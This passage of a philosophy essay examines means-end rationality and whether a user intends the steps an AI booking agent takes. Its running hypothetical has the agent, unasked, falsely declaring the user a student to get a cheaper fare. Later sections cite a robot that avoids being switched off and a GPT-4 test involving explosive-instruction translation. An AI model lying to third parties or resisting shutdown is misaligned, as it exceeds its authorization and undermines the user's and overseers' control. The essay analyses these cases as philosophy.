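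A 60 per cent chance does not seem to support the belief that she will arrive. If she told her colleagues flatly that she would be there, she would mislead them much as Grice's concert-goer misled his listener. So if intending involves believing, either she believes more than her evidence supports, or she doesn't intend to be in Lisbon and only has it as a goal. Neither description seems to fit a woman who has handed over her card, cleared her Thursday and would look for another flight if the agent failed.

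On Robert Audi's view, people who intend something need only believe that it is more likely than not to happen. Brunero, who doesn't endorse this view, illustrates it with basketball players who know their own career records. Wilt Chamberlain made 51 per cent of his free throws and Ben Wallace 42 per cent, so Chamberlain would have intended to score and Wallace would only have hoped to. It seems odd to draw a line between them when both were doing the same thing. In the user's case, the line would fall between a booking with thirteen steps, which has a 51 per cent chance of success, and one with fourteen, which has a 49 per cent chance, so one more form to fill in would turn her intention into a hope. Brunero's own weak claim avoids this result, because at either figure she is far from certain to fail.

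The numbers also cause trouble for closure, on which Setiya's derivation relies. If a 95 per cent chance of success is enough for belief, the user can reasonably believe of each of the ten steps that it will succeed. By applying closure repeatedly, she can reach the belief that all ten will succeed, which has only a 60 per cent chance of being true. A cognitivist could deny that 95 per cent is enough for belief, but then people would have few beliefs about the future and, if cognitivism is right, few intentions. It seems better to restrict closure to short inferences, such as the one from two beliefs that Setiya needs. The problem arises for beliefs of all kinds, but anyone who uses closure to explain the requirement has to deal with it.

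The user can improve her chances by planning to check on the agent. Suppose she intends to look at her phone at lunch and, if the agent has failed, would have a 90 per cent chance of booking a seat herself. Her chance of success is the agent's 60 per cent plus nine-tenths of the remaining 40, or 96 per cent, which makes it much more reasonable for her to believe she will arrive. Setiya's formulas don't require her to intend to check, because she may well reach Lisbon without checking. But if she drops that intention and still believes she will arrive, she no longer has good evidence for her belief. A cognitivist can criticize her for this without appealing, as Broome might, to a separate requirement to intend the best means.

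If Marušić and Schwenkler are right, her practical reasoning can make it rational for her to believe that she will check her phone. But to rationally believe that the agent will enter the right date, she needs evidence about the agent, because her deciding that it will has no effect on whether it does.

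## Kolodny's account: reasons pass to means and coherence adds nothing

Setiya traces the requirement to intend necessary means back to rules for belief, but Niko Kolodny denies that there is any separate requirement. On his view, the user in Berlin has reasons to be in Lisbon on Thursday, and these reasons also support instructing the agent. If she intends to go but doesn't intend to instruct it, she is going against her reasons in at least one of these respects, and the incoherence is not a further fault. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note in *Structural Rationality* that Kolodny still keeps at least one rule about how attitudes fit together, the one the niece breaks when she believes she ought to visit her uncle but doesn't intend to.

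### Reasons that do not depend on having the end

Kolodny's view builds on Raz's facilitative principle, according to which a person with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help her do it. In Raz's example, someone with a reason to be in Oxford has a reason to fill up the car and drive there, take the train or the bus, or beg a lift from a friend.

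A person can have a reason to take the means to an end she has not adopted. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and does not aim to feed her two-year-old properly. She still has a reason to feed him, and Raz thinks it would make no sense to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. That reason comes from the value of feeding the child, so it does not depend on her ends.

The principle has limits. If a strike has grounded all flights to Easter Island, Raz has no reason to buy a ticket there, although he still has a reason to visit his grandmother on the island. Defeated reasons don't pass to means either. Suppose someone can see only one of three good films, and should see the first or the second rather than the third. She has a reason to buy a ticket for the first and a reason to buy one for the second, but no reason to buy one for the third. Finally, a person has a reason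 to take the steps within a plan only if she has adopted the plan and is pursuing it. If flight A leaves at eight and flight B at noon, the user has no reason to set an early alarm until she plans to fly on A.

### How likely the means is to help

White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, quotes Kolodny's principle that if there is a reason for someone to achieve an end, and some chance that an action would help her achieve it, then she has a reason to do that action. The strength of this reason depends on how strong her reason for the end is and how large the chance is. The principle mentions neither necessary nor sufficient means.

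The principle deals well with doubt, which caused trouble for both Broome and the cognitivists. In the earlier example, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of success, and if it fails, the user could probably fix the problem by looking at her phone at lunch. The chance that looking will help her get to Lisbon is nine-tenths of 40 per cent, or 36 per cent, so she has a substantial reason to look. If the agent succeeded 99 times in 100, the chance would be only 0.9 per cent, and she might reasonably leave her phone in her bag. We don't have to decide whether she believes outright that the agent will succeed. Similarly, the traveller whose donkey brays on half of all mornings has a good reason to set an alarm, which he is ignoring.

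Philosophers have tested principles like this one against a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. He ought to review it, and he can do so only if he accepts the invitation, but if he accepts, he very probably won't write the review. His colleague Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that she very probably would write it. On Kolodny's principle, Procrastinate has a weaker reason to accept than Dispatch has, which seems right.

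The case is harder for the stronger principle that people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do, which implies that Procrastinate ought to accept. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to accept and write the review, but also that he ought to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that if both were true, Procrastinate could not do everything he ought to do. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that Kiesewetter's defence of the stronger principle needs two assumptions that we should not accept without qualification. One is that people can always do everything they ought to do, and the other concerns how reasons pass to means.

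A user who sleeps through every early alarm is in Procrastinate's position if the only seat left to Lisbon is on a non-refundable 6 a.m. flight. A friend might tell her to get up, and also tell her not to waste her money on the ticket. Both seem like good advice, even though she can't follow both and still reach Lisbon. Kolodny's principle explains why she has little reason to buy the ticket, but it doesn't excuse her for staying in bed.

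### Headaches, bread and a second drug

Broome's hunger case is more awkward for Kolodny. Killing yourself is certain to prevent hunger this afternoon, so Kolodny's principle implies that you have a reason to do it. Kolodny, like Raz and Schroeder, replies that this sounds absurd only because other reasons heavily outweigh this one.

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, give two arguments against this reply. First, claims about heavily outweighed reasons often don't sound absurd. If you could save either a thousand valuable paintings or one other valuable painting, it is natural to say that you also have a reason to save the one. Second, we can make clear in advance that "a reason" need not be strong enough to matter. Suppose a president has a mild headache, which he could cure with a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him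 and hundreds of thousands of other people. Even after this warning, it seems wrong to say that his headache gives him a reason to launch the missile. The second argument is a good one, because the explanation of why such claims sound absurd should no longer apply once everyone has heard the warning.

A principle that passes reasons from ends to means causes further trouble when it is applied to its own results. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny has a reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. To do that, he must bake a loaf, so he has a reason to bake one. One way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant loaf, but this would leave no flour for the cake. Applying the principle again would give him a reason to bake the giant loaf. It would be strange if his reason to put on the display gave him a reason to do something that would ruin it.

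Millsap also shows how to derive a reason for anything. The user can reach Lisbon only if she either reaches Lisbon or sets fire to her kitchen. Setting fire to her kitchen is sufficient for doing one or the other. So if reasons pass first to necessary means and then to sufficient ones, her reason to reach Lisbon is also a reason to set fire to her kitchen.

Kiesewetter and Gertken block such chains by requiring that the original reason not itself be instrumental. Kenny's reason to bake a loaf comes from his reason to make the display, so it can't generate a reason to bake a giant loaf. His reason to make the display doesn't generate one either, because a giant loaf doesn't help with the display.

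In the encyclopedia's last case, a doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. If he also gives her a second drug, it will neutralize the first for a while and then combine with it to form a third drug, which will relieve the pain. The second drug would be part of the cause of her relief, so by Kolodny's principle, as White quotes it, the doctor has a reason to give it. But he seems to have no such reason, and even the slightest trouble involved in giving the second drug would be a decisive reason not to.

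White excludes superfluous steps from his own account. If he has a reason to give a toast at his brother's wedding, making a speech and later doing the Worm on the dance floor would together be sufficient, but the speech alone would be enough, so the Worm is superfluous. Similarly, a user whose agent is certain to book her a seat has no reason to book another. If the agent has only a 60 per cent chance of booking one, a refundable second booking isn't superfluous, and she may have a good reason to make it.

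### A reason to take some means or other

Kiesewetter and Gertken propose an alternative to Kolodny's generous principle. On their view, reasons pass to necessary means and to anything that is a necessary part of one of the best ways of achieving the end, where "best" means best overall, not just cheapest or quickest. Beyond that, someone with a non-instrumental reason to do something has a reason to *take means* to doing it, but not necessarily a reason to take each particular means. The president has a reason to do something about his headache, but no reason to launch the missile.

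One argument for the more generous view uses a rescue case. You could reach someone stranded on an island quickly by boat, or by swimming for several exhausting hours. You have more reason to swim than to do nothing, so it seems you must have some reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that "more reason" can mean only that swimming is the better option overall. For example, you have more reason to touch your nose than to kill an innocent person, even if you have no reason to touch your nose.

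They also explain how someone can take a means for a reason even when no reason specifically favours that means. Buridan's ass starved between two equally attractive piles of hay because it had no decisive reason to eat from the left pile and none to eat from the right. But it did have decisive reason to eat from one or the other, and eating from either pile would have been a way of doing that. Likewise, a user who tosses a coin to choose A over an equally good B acts for a reason, because booking A is a way of getting to Lisbon.

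### What the incoherent person has got wrong

If reasons pass to means in some such way, Kolodny still has to explain why a person who is incoherent always seems to have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that the combination of attitudes can never be the one a person ought to have. Applied to the user at eleven o'clock, when she rightly believes that she will get to Lisbon only if she intends to instruct the agent, it runs as follows:

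1. As long as she doesn't intend to instruct the agent, her evidence is that she will not be in Lisbon.
2. If her evidence is that she will not be there, she has no reason to intend to be there, because the intention would be pointless.
3. She has some reason not to have a pointless intention.
4. So she has more reason to intend neither than to intend to be in Lisbon without intending to instruct the agent.

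The argument shows that she ought not to have her current combination of intentions, because there is a better one. It doesn't settle which combination she ought to have. Perhaps she ought to intend both the trip and the instruction.

The argument compares whole combinations because an intention changes what is likely to happen, and so can change a person's reasons for other intentions. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who intends to water the garden will probably water it, so he has less reason to intend to dry the laundry there at the same time. Following T. M. Scanlon, Kolodny calls this the predictive significance of intention. It differs from a demand for coherence because it depends on what the intention makes likely, and some intentions, such as intending to become King of France, have little effect on the future.

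People can be wrong about what they intend, which casts doubt on the first step of the argument, as it does on the last step of Setiya's derivation. Suppose also that the user ought to take the trip and ought to instruct the agent, but she becomes coherent by giving up the trip and her belief about how to get there. She still lacks the intentions she ought to have, but she seems to have satisfied some requirement, and Kolodny's account needs to explain why.

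Kolodny offers an error theory, which explains why coherence seems to have authority without accepting that it has any. A person who notices that she is incoherent can tell that one of her attitudes must change, so she ought to form a view about which one. If she follows that view, she does what she believes her reasons require. When other people tell her that rationality requires a change, they are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. She may be wrong about her reasons, but the demand seems genuine to her because she believes she has them.

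One difficulty is that people can become coherent while going against their own judgement. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss, but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, believing this is necessary for the killing. Her means now fit her end, but she hasn't followed her own view about what to change. Another difficulty is that incoherence looks like a fault even to observers, who may not share the person's beliefs about her reasons. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the error theory fails and sketches a way for rationality to have genuine authority. These are serious problems for Kolodny's claim that rationality's authority is only apparent, but they don't affect his argument about the combination of intentions.

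### Ends that a person may take or leave

A simpler way to do without a demand for coherence would be to claim that an incoherent person always has at least one attitude that, judged on its own, she ought not to have, or lacks one that she ought to have. The standard objection concerns ends that are permitted but not required. In Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example, you may go to the supermarket today or not, and you can get there only by bike. You intend to go and know that you must get on your bike now, but you don't intend to. Your reasons permit the intention to go, support the belief that you must get on your bike now, and don't require you to get on it. Each attitude is acceptable on its own, but the combination is irrational.

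Kolodny replies that forming an intention can change your reasons. Once you intend to go to the supermarket, getting on the bike is more likely to get you there, so your reasons may now require a step they previously only permitted. Kiesewetter points instead to the resources people waste by keeping intentions they won't carry out.

White thinks Kolodny's reply gives intentions too much power. Suppose the user has some reason to go to Lisbon and a much stronger reason to go to a friend's wedding in Oslo on the same day. She intends to go to Lisbon, so she would probably use a ticket to Lisbon, while a ticket to Oslo would probably go unused. Kolodny's principle can then give her more reason to buy the Lisbon ticket, just because she has made the worse choice. White regards this as a milder form of the bootstrapping that Kolodny wanted to avoid.

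Kolodny could answer that the best combination is still for the user both to intend to go to the wedding and to buy the ticket to Oslo. A friend who was certain that the user would never go might sensibly advise her not to buy that ticket. But this doesn't fully answer White, whose objection is about the user's own deliberation. When she is deciding where to go, she shouldn't treat her choice as a fact and use it to predict how useful each ticket will be.

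White's solution is to change what reasons for means support. He imagines having time either to visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north, or to see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both would be good ways to spend the afternoon. If he has decided on the exhibition, it is odd to say he has a reason to walk north, because he would only have to turn around. White says he has a reason to *walk north in order to visit Gilly*. That reason does not support walking north for no purpose or while trying to get to the exhibition.

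The same idea explains why some excuses fail. Suppose White ought to join a protest but has an equally good reason to visit his mother in hospital, and can't do both. He could justify skipping the protest in order to visit her, but not in order to watch *Seinfeld*. In general, if a person has a reason to achieve an end, she has a reason to take each non-superfluous step in a course of action of hers that would achieve it, *in order to* achieve the end in that way. This principle lets intentions matter without creating or strengthening reasons, and it seems better than Kolodny's for someone who has not yet decided what to do.

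### Three reasons to be coherent

Defenders of coherence have tried to explain why people ought to be coherent as such. The reason would have to apply to beliefs and intentions at once, and such a reason is hard to find because evidence supports beliefs, while the value of acting supports intentions. As with the ruler, a reason that other reasons could outweigh would not be enough.

According to Way, someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take steps toward it, and this effort is wasted if she doesn't intend a step she needs. But a user who delegates may waste very little effort. Suppose she intends to take a trip and knows that the agent will fail unless she intends to leave her laptop on, but she doesn't intend to. Because the agent is comparing fares and tracking progress, her intention to go may take hardly any of her attention all afternoon. She is still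 as clearly incoherent as someone who spends the afternoon planning the journey.

Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, and that people have a reason to govern themselves for its own sake. This reason applies on every occasion, however little effort is at stake, because each case of incoherence is a failure of self-governance. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that a proposal of this kind has to show both that coherence is necessary for self-governance and that there is always a reason to govern oneself. The second claim is doubtful for the ruler, since it isn't obvious that he has any reason to govern himself better when he is planning a murder.

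Worsnip thinks the relevant reasons concern how to deliberate. On his view, the user should rule out going to Lisbon without arranging a seat, rather than compare it with staying at home. This explains why incoherence seems different from a poor choice, since people don't normally weigh options they have ruled out. But his reason for ruling it out is that it is fitting to deliberate in a way that respects coherence. Someone who already finds the coherence requirement compelling may accept that, but it is unlikely to persuade Kolodny.

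### From the user's reasons to the agent's steps

All these principles connect a person's reasons with her own actions. For Kiesewetter and Gertken, a means for someone is something that *she* can do intentionally and that will help her achieve her end. White likewise requires that the person with the reason perform the course of action. So the user's reason to be in Lisbon is a reason for her to instruct the agent, give it her card, look at her phone and go to the airport. None of these principles makes it a reason for the agent to book a seat.

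Raz's example of begging a lift shows the difference. His reason to be in Oxford is a reason for him to ask his friend for a lift, but the friend needs his own reason to drive, which he may have because he likes Raz or has promised to help. If reasons passed directly from one person's end to another's actions, the user's promise to attend the meeting would give a stranger with the last seat a reason to give it up, even if he had no reason to help her. It seems that he has a reason to give up his seat only if he has a reason to help her.

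Her reasons can still bear on what the agent does, because she can influence it. If A is the best flight, she has a reason to get the agent to book A. She could name the flight in her instruction, or tell the agent to choose a direct flight and state nothing false. Once it has booked A, her reasons support boarding it. They support the agent's choice in the sense that it produced a booking she had reason to bring about, but this does not make the booking her action.

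### Whether her reasons support the lie

Suppose first that the user is booking for herself. Her only reason that could support the false declaration is her reason to be in Lisbon, and nothing has defeated it.

| Principle | If A and B also have seats | If only C has a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | A reason to follow the plan of flying on C, but a reason to make the declaration only once she is pursuing that plan | The same, except that there is no other plan |
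| Kolodny | A reason to make the declaration, because it would help her get there | The same |
| Kiesewetter and Gertken | No reason to make the declaration, unless C is among the best ways to get there | A reason to make it, because it is necessary |
| White | A reason to make it in order to reach Lisbon on C | The same |

Kiesewetter and Gertken give the most believable answer when all three flights are available. The user has a reason to get to Lisbon somehow. Since two honest flights would get her there, it is hard to see why her reason to attend a meeting should count even slightly in favour of lying.

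C is 30 euros cheaper than B, but a reason to save 30 euros doesn't make the lie necessary either, since she could save that much by eating somewhere cheaper in Lisbon. At most, she has a reason to save the money in some way or other.

When only C has a seat, even the narrower principle gives the user a reason to lie. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty with a college that can improve its policy only if someone kills an old don who vetoes every change. A reason to improve the policy would then be a reason to kill him. It may still be false that anyone *ought* to kill him, because the need for a killing is a strong reason not to pursue the improvement. Lying to an airline is much less serious, but similar reasoning applies. If she can reach Lisbon only by lying, that counts against going, and she ought to stay in Berlin unless the meeting is important enough.

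When the agent makes the declaration, her reason to be in Lisbon can at most support her getting the agent to lie or allowing it to. On the narrower principle, it doesn't support even that if A and B still have seats, because she could tell the agent to book either of them. A user who chose this agent because it falsely claims student fares still intends the lie. Conversely, her reasons support joining the loyalty scheme she has never heard of, because she can't get a seat otherwise, but she doesn't intend to join.

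## Whether a user can intend steps that another carries out

The user in Berlin may intend that the agent book her a seat even if nothing requires her to. Some philosophers would say that she can't, because people can intend only their own actions. On their view, she can intend to instruct the agent and can expect it to book a seat, but she can't intend the booking. If they are right, a step the agent takes can be a means she intends only if it is also her own action.

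### Intending to and intending that

Philosophers use the name "own action condition" for the claim that a person can intend only their own actions. Annette Baier defended it in the 1970s, and John Searle and David Velleman later did too. Ordinary speech seems to support it, since we usually say that someone intends *to* do something, meaning that they will do it themselves. People sometimes say "I intend that the house be clean by Friday", but a supporter of the condition can treat this as short for "I intend to do what it takes to get the house clean by Friday".

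Bruce Vermazen and Bratman reject the condition that people can intend only their own actions. One of Bratman's counterexamples is a parent who intends that his son tidy his room. Broome's formula also allows such intentions, because its last clause is "N intends at t that m", and m can be any proposition, including one about what somebody else does. The formula doesn't prove that such intentions exist, since a supporter of the condition could also read Broome's "intends that" as shorthand for "intends to bring it about that".

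The fullest argument against the condition comes from Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*. He begins with a simpler attitude than intention, which he calls aiming:

1. What distinguishes one aim from another is its goal, the state of affairs toward which someone directs her efforts.
2. Any state of affairs that can guide those efforts can be a goal, including a remote effect of what she does, a result of her doing nothing, or another person's action.
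3. Intentions differ from aims because they should be stable and consistent with one another, reach further into the future, usually belong to more reflective creatures, and often come with plans. None of these differences limits the goal to her own actions.
4. So a person can intend that something be so, even if somebody else brings it about.

Ferrero also explains why the condition is tempting. To carry out an intention, a person must always start by using her own powers. If a stranger happened to send the user a ticket to Lisbon, she would get the seat she wanted, but she would not have achieved what she intended. Her success therefore always comes from her own agency, but her agency doesn't have to be what she intends.

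His account lets us say exactly how her own actions figure in what she intends. She might have any of these intentions:

- I intend that I be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday.
- I intend that, by way of my booking a seat, I be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday.
- I intend that I get to Lisbon by noon on Thursday by way of my booking a seat.

In the middle version, the user expects to get there by booking a seat herself, but she would be happy for somebody else to book it. In the last version, booking it herself is part of her end. Ferrero's example is a man who intends to arrive at a party only by driving there, because he wants to show off his new car. Another agent's actions can also be either an expected means or part of the end. After delegating, the user may intend that she be in Lisbon by Thursday noon by way of the agent's booking a seat.

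This seems the most natural description of what she intends, and it doesn't mention flight C or a student fare. The "by way of" clause gives what Ferrero calls a recipe, which includes only some of the steps a person expects. So if we reject the own action condition, she can intend what the agent does, but only as far as her recipe describes it.

A conference talk, *I intend that we J* (2020), goes further, with cases in which someone intends that a group do something without intending to do anything that would contribute to it. The talk also disputes the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's argument that "intending that" is really a form of "intending to". If the talk is right, the user can keep intending that she and the agent get the booking done when she has nothing left to do herself.

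### Settling what another will settle

Velleman's objection is to the third step of Ferrero's argument. He thinks that intentions resolve the questions people deliberate about, and so settle what will happen. This makes it hard to see how anyone could intend another person's action:

1. To intend that something happen is to settle that it will happen.
2. If it depends on another person's decision, that person settles whether it will happen.
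3. I cannot settle a question while regarding it as one that someone else will settle.
4. So I cannot intend what depends on another person's decision.

In Bratman's example, a father can order, bribe or beg his son to tidy his room, but if the son is free not to, the father seemingly cannot settle that the son will.

Bratman replies that a person can settle something that depends on someone else's decision if she can predict that decision. Suppose the father knows that his son always tidies his room when asked. The father settles whether the room will be tidy by deciding that it will be and asking his son, even though the son also makes a decision. This is a good reply to the third step, since you can do something freely even if I am confident that you will. Critics worry that it treats a partner as one more fact to plan around. That complaint may be fair between friends, but few people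 would object to treating software that way.

Velleman's own solution is that people can settle a question together by making conditional commitments. When I say I will help paint the house if you will, and you say the same to me, we have jointly settled that we will paint it. An agent that needs approval for a purchase works a little like this, since it will book a seat if the user approves, and she settles the matter by approving.

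The objection may not apply to an agent that needs no approval. If the agent makes no decisions, only the user has anything to settle. Getting the seat may still depend on whether the airline's website is working, but people intend many things that depend on luck. If the agent does make decisions, then according to Bratman's reply, the user can still intend the booking as long as she can predict that the agent will make it.

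His reply also limits what the user intends. At eleven o'clock she may predict that the agent will book a seat, so she can settle that she will have one, but she can't have settled that it will be C because she has no idea the agent will book it. The other user chose this agent because it falsely claims student fares, so that user can predict the false declaration and has settled on it.

The user settled the question when she gave the instruction, and she can keep her intention without settling it again while the agent runs. Ferrero points out that someone can achieve a goal just by watching events take a favourable course, ready to step in if they don't. A user who plans to check her phone at lunch is doing something similar, though she isn't watching the whole time.

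### The agent as an instrument

A typist writes a letter, even though her fingers strike the keys. On the instrument model, a user acts through an agent in the same way. The user could then intend the booking even under the own action condition, because the booking would be her own action.

On this model, the user booked flight C and told the airline that she was a student, but it doesn't follow that she intended to do either. A typist whose finger slips may send an invoice for 1,200 euros when she intended to ask for 120. Many philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, say that an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The user's action was intentional under the description "getting a seat to Lisbon" but not under "booking flight C", and still less under "making a false declaration".

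On the instrument model, the AI system needs no goals, makes no decisions, and only has to respond dependably to what the user does. But a typist also guides her fingers the whole time and corrects a wrong letter when she sees it. Ferrero calls this a course of active guidance, which can include long periods of doing nothing, as when a driver lets her car roll downhill while staying ready to brake.

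A user who watches the agent's screen with her hand near the stop button resembles that driver, but the user in her meeting does not. While she is away, the software detects that a page has failed to load, tries another website and compares the fares there. If that counts as guidance, it is not hers. Ferrero says that when I intend another person's action, I intend the success of *their* course of guidance, which is separate from mine.

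So the same program can be one user's instrument without being another's. Even a person's own later actions can fall outside what she is now guiding. In Ferrero's example, someone who expects to be lazy tomorrow sets up a device today that will manipulate him into exercising, treating tomorrow's exercise as he would treat somebody else's. A user has at best this kind of control over an agent she has started and left alone, so the instrument model fits supervised agents much better than unsupervised ones.

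### The agent as a proxy

In proxy agency, what one person or group does counts, under the right conditions, as the act of another. Ludwig's examples in *Proxy Agency* (2017) include a spokesperson whose statement counts as an organization's announcement, and lawyers whose filing counts as a corporation's filing for bankruptcy. Ludwig notes that individuals, as well as groups, can have proxies.

On the proxy model, the agent's booking of C counts as the user's if her authorization covers it, whether or not she intended it. For example, a shareholder who appoints a proxy for the annual meeting may, through that proxy, vote for a motion she has never heard of. Permission to buy a ticket might cover the purchase of C but not the false declaration.

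The model works only if other people cooperate. A banknote works as money only because people accept it as money, and a spokesperson's words count as a company's only because people accept that she speaks for it. Philosophers say the banknote has a status function. The spokesperson also has a status role, because she has to exercise her own agency to perform her function, such as by deciding how to phrase an answer and when to say nothing.

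It is doubtful whether an AI agent can have such a role. *Proxy Responsibility*, which draws on Ludwig's work, defines proxy agency as a genuine form of agency, meaning the capacity to act intentionally on the basis of autonomous decisions. A proxy acts for someone else when there is a reason to use one, such as the other person's lack of time or expertise. The user about to enter her meeting clearly has such a reason, but the agent is her proxy in this sense only if it acts intentionally.

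If it doesn't, it could still have a status function without a role. A vending machine decides nothing, but when it drops a bar of chocolate, its owner has sold one. The airline's side of the booking probably works the same way, since its website confirms the sale without anyone at the airline knowing. The agent's purchase could likewise count as the user's. This weaker version of the model requires only that people accept the software's outputs as hers, and it explains at least as well as the stronger version why C would be her booking.

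### The agent as a partner

Bratman's account of shared intention makes use of intending that something be so. Suppose two people intend to paint a house together. On his account:

- Each intends that they paint the house.
- Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and through subplans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if they can all be carried out together. If one person plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it all blue, their subplans don't mesh. If one cares only about the colour and the other only about the price, a cheap red paint will satisfy both. They don't need the same subplans, and neither needs to know all of the other's.

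On the partner model, the user and the agent share the end of getting her to Lisbon. She plans to arrive by noon on Thursday and spend less than 400 euros, and flight C meshes with both plans. But if she also plans to deal honestly with the airline, she and the agent can't both carry out their subplans, even if her instruction never mentioned honesty. In that case, booking C isn't a way of doing what she intended them to do together.

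If nothing in the user's plans conflicts with the declaration, booking C can be part of their joint activity without her intending it. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do so through subplans that mesh, whatever those turn out to be, and one may buy the paint from a shop the other has never heard of. Similarly, the user could truthfully say "we booked C" without ever having been settled on C.

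This model requires the most of the AI system, which would have to intend that the two of them get her to Lisbon, and to adjust its subplans to hers because she has intentions of her own. Chai and Railton observe that people still supply most of the goals of current systems. A partner can get its end from somebody else, since friends often adopt each other's projects. But a friend can also refuse, or ask whether a video call would do instead of the trip.

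Chai and Railton think AI agents should become "genuine collaborators on joint tasks, with some critical perspective", rather than tools or extensions of people. They describe an agent that has learned which films and showings someone prefers. When asked to buy her a ticket for a particular evening, it looks up what is on, reads the reviews and chooses for her. It fits its steps to preferences she has not stated on this occasion, which is part of what a partner does. A collaborator with a critical perspective would also tell the user in Berlin, before booking C, that it is a student fare.

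They also imagine an assistant that takes over so many of a person's daily tasks that it becomes her proxy. They worry that she might lose her own skills and come to doubt whether she is in a position to question what it does. This would affect the partner model too, because a user who no longer forms views about how to travel has few subplans of her own, and nearly anything the agent does will mesh with them. Meshing is then poor evidence that she and the agent are acting together.

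### A test for what the system intends

The stronger proxy model and the partner model apply only if the agent has intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for whether a system has them. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have served it equally well, had that alternative been certain to produce the same outcome.

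In one of their cases, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows the fire will destroy it.

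The formal definition uses a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decision, its consequences and the agent's utility, a number measuring how good things are for it. A policy is a rule for making the decision, and a setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. An agent following policy π intentionally causes certain outcomes in a setting if there are a set of variables Y, a set of settings W for each of them, and an alternative policy π′ such that:

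The expected utility of π is at most that of π′ when each variable in Y has, in its settings W, the value that π would have given it.

Y must include the outcomes in question, and their settings must include the one we are asking about. Nothing smaller than Y and W may satisfy the inequality. This last condition excludes side effects. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if both the insurance money and the destruction of the car were guaranteed, but guaranteeing the money alone is enough, so the destruction of the car is excluded.

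To apply the definition to flight C, suppose the agent scores 400 minus the price in euros if it gets the user a seat on a flight that arrives in time, and 0 if it doesn't. Booking C with the false declaration scores 280. Without the declaration, the airline would reject the booking and the agent would score 0. If the airline were guaranteed to record the user as a student anyway, booking C without the declaration would also score 280, and the inequality would hold because 280 ≤ 280. Without that guarantee, the inequality fails because 280 is more than 0. So on this definition, the agent intends that the airline record the user as a student.

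Suppose the declaration also puts her on a mailing list for student discounts. Even if she were guaranteed to be on the list, the honest attempt to book C would still score 0, so the agent doesn't intend to put her on it. What the agent intends also depends on how it represents the world. Another agent might copy the word "student" from an old profile without representing any connection between that word and the fare. It would make the same false declaration without intending that the airline record her as a student.

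Nobody can directly observe an AI system's utility or its picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. A tester makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose the best policy under every such change and switches policies only when doing so gives it strictly higher utility.

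They tried this on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin. Because the advice changed once help was certain, they count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help. A tester could run the same check on flight C by giving the agent an account that the airline already lists as a student's and seeing whether the agent still makes the declaration.

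Another of their trials shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, C-4, but refused to do so when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made it clear what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless. The test works only if the tester can make the outcome certain without changing anything else that matters, which is hard with a system that reacts to small changes of wording.

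### Whether such systems have intentions

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version also covers a very wide range of systems. A thermostat turns the heating off on a sunny day, when the room will be warm anyway, so it seems to intend that the room be warm. They answer that it is more appropriate to say a system has intentions the better we can model it as rationally maximizing utility. That makes intention a matter of degree, and they consider it unclear how well language models can be modelled this way.

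The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" to language models, because they encourage people to think of the models as human. Ward and colleagues believe that a precise, testable definition avoids this problem. Such a definition gives "intends" a clear meaning, but that may not be what the word means when we apply it to the user.

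There is good reason to think it isn't. In another of their examples, a robot fetches coffee, which requires it to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off. If it succeeds, by their definition it intends every necessary step. They regard this as an advantage because it makes means and ends fit together. But a person can be incoherent by intending an end without intending the necessary means. Their definition doesn't allow the robot a comparable incoherence, because the robot's intended steps follow from its success.

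The definition also counts some welcome side effects as intended. The doctor in the full hospital gives morphine to relieve a patient's pain, knowing that it will kill the patient and free a bed. Suppose that on balance the doctor prefers that the bed become free, and that her only alternative is to withhold the drug. Withholding it would be as good as giving it if both the relief and the death were guaranteed, but not if only the relief were, because the bed would still be occupied. So by the definition she intends the death, even if she would have given the drug anyway and never settled on the death as her way of freeing the bed.

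The definition therefore seems to describe something closer to Ferrero's aiming than to intention. A system that aims at something directs its behaviour toward that goal, but aims, unlike intentions, don't have to be stable or fit together. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from its intentions for the future. Showing that the agent declared the user a student to get a cheap fare would not show that it has plans like those of Bratman's painters.

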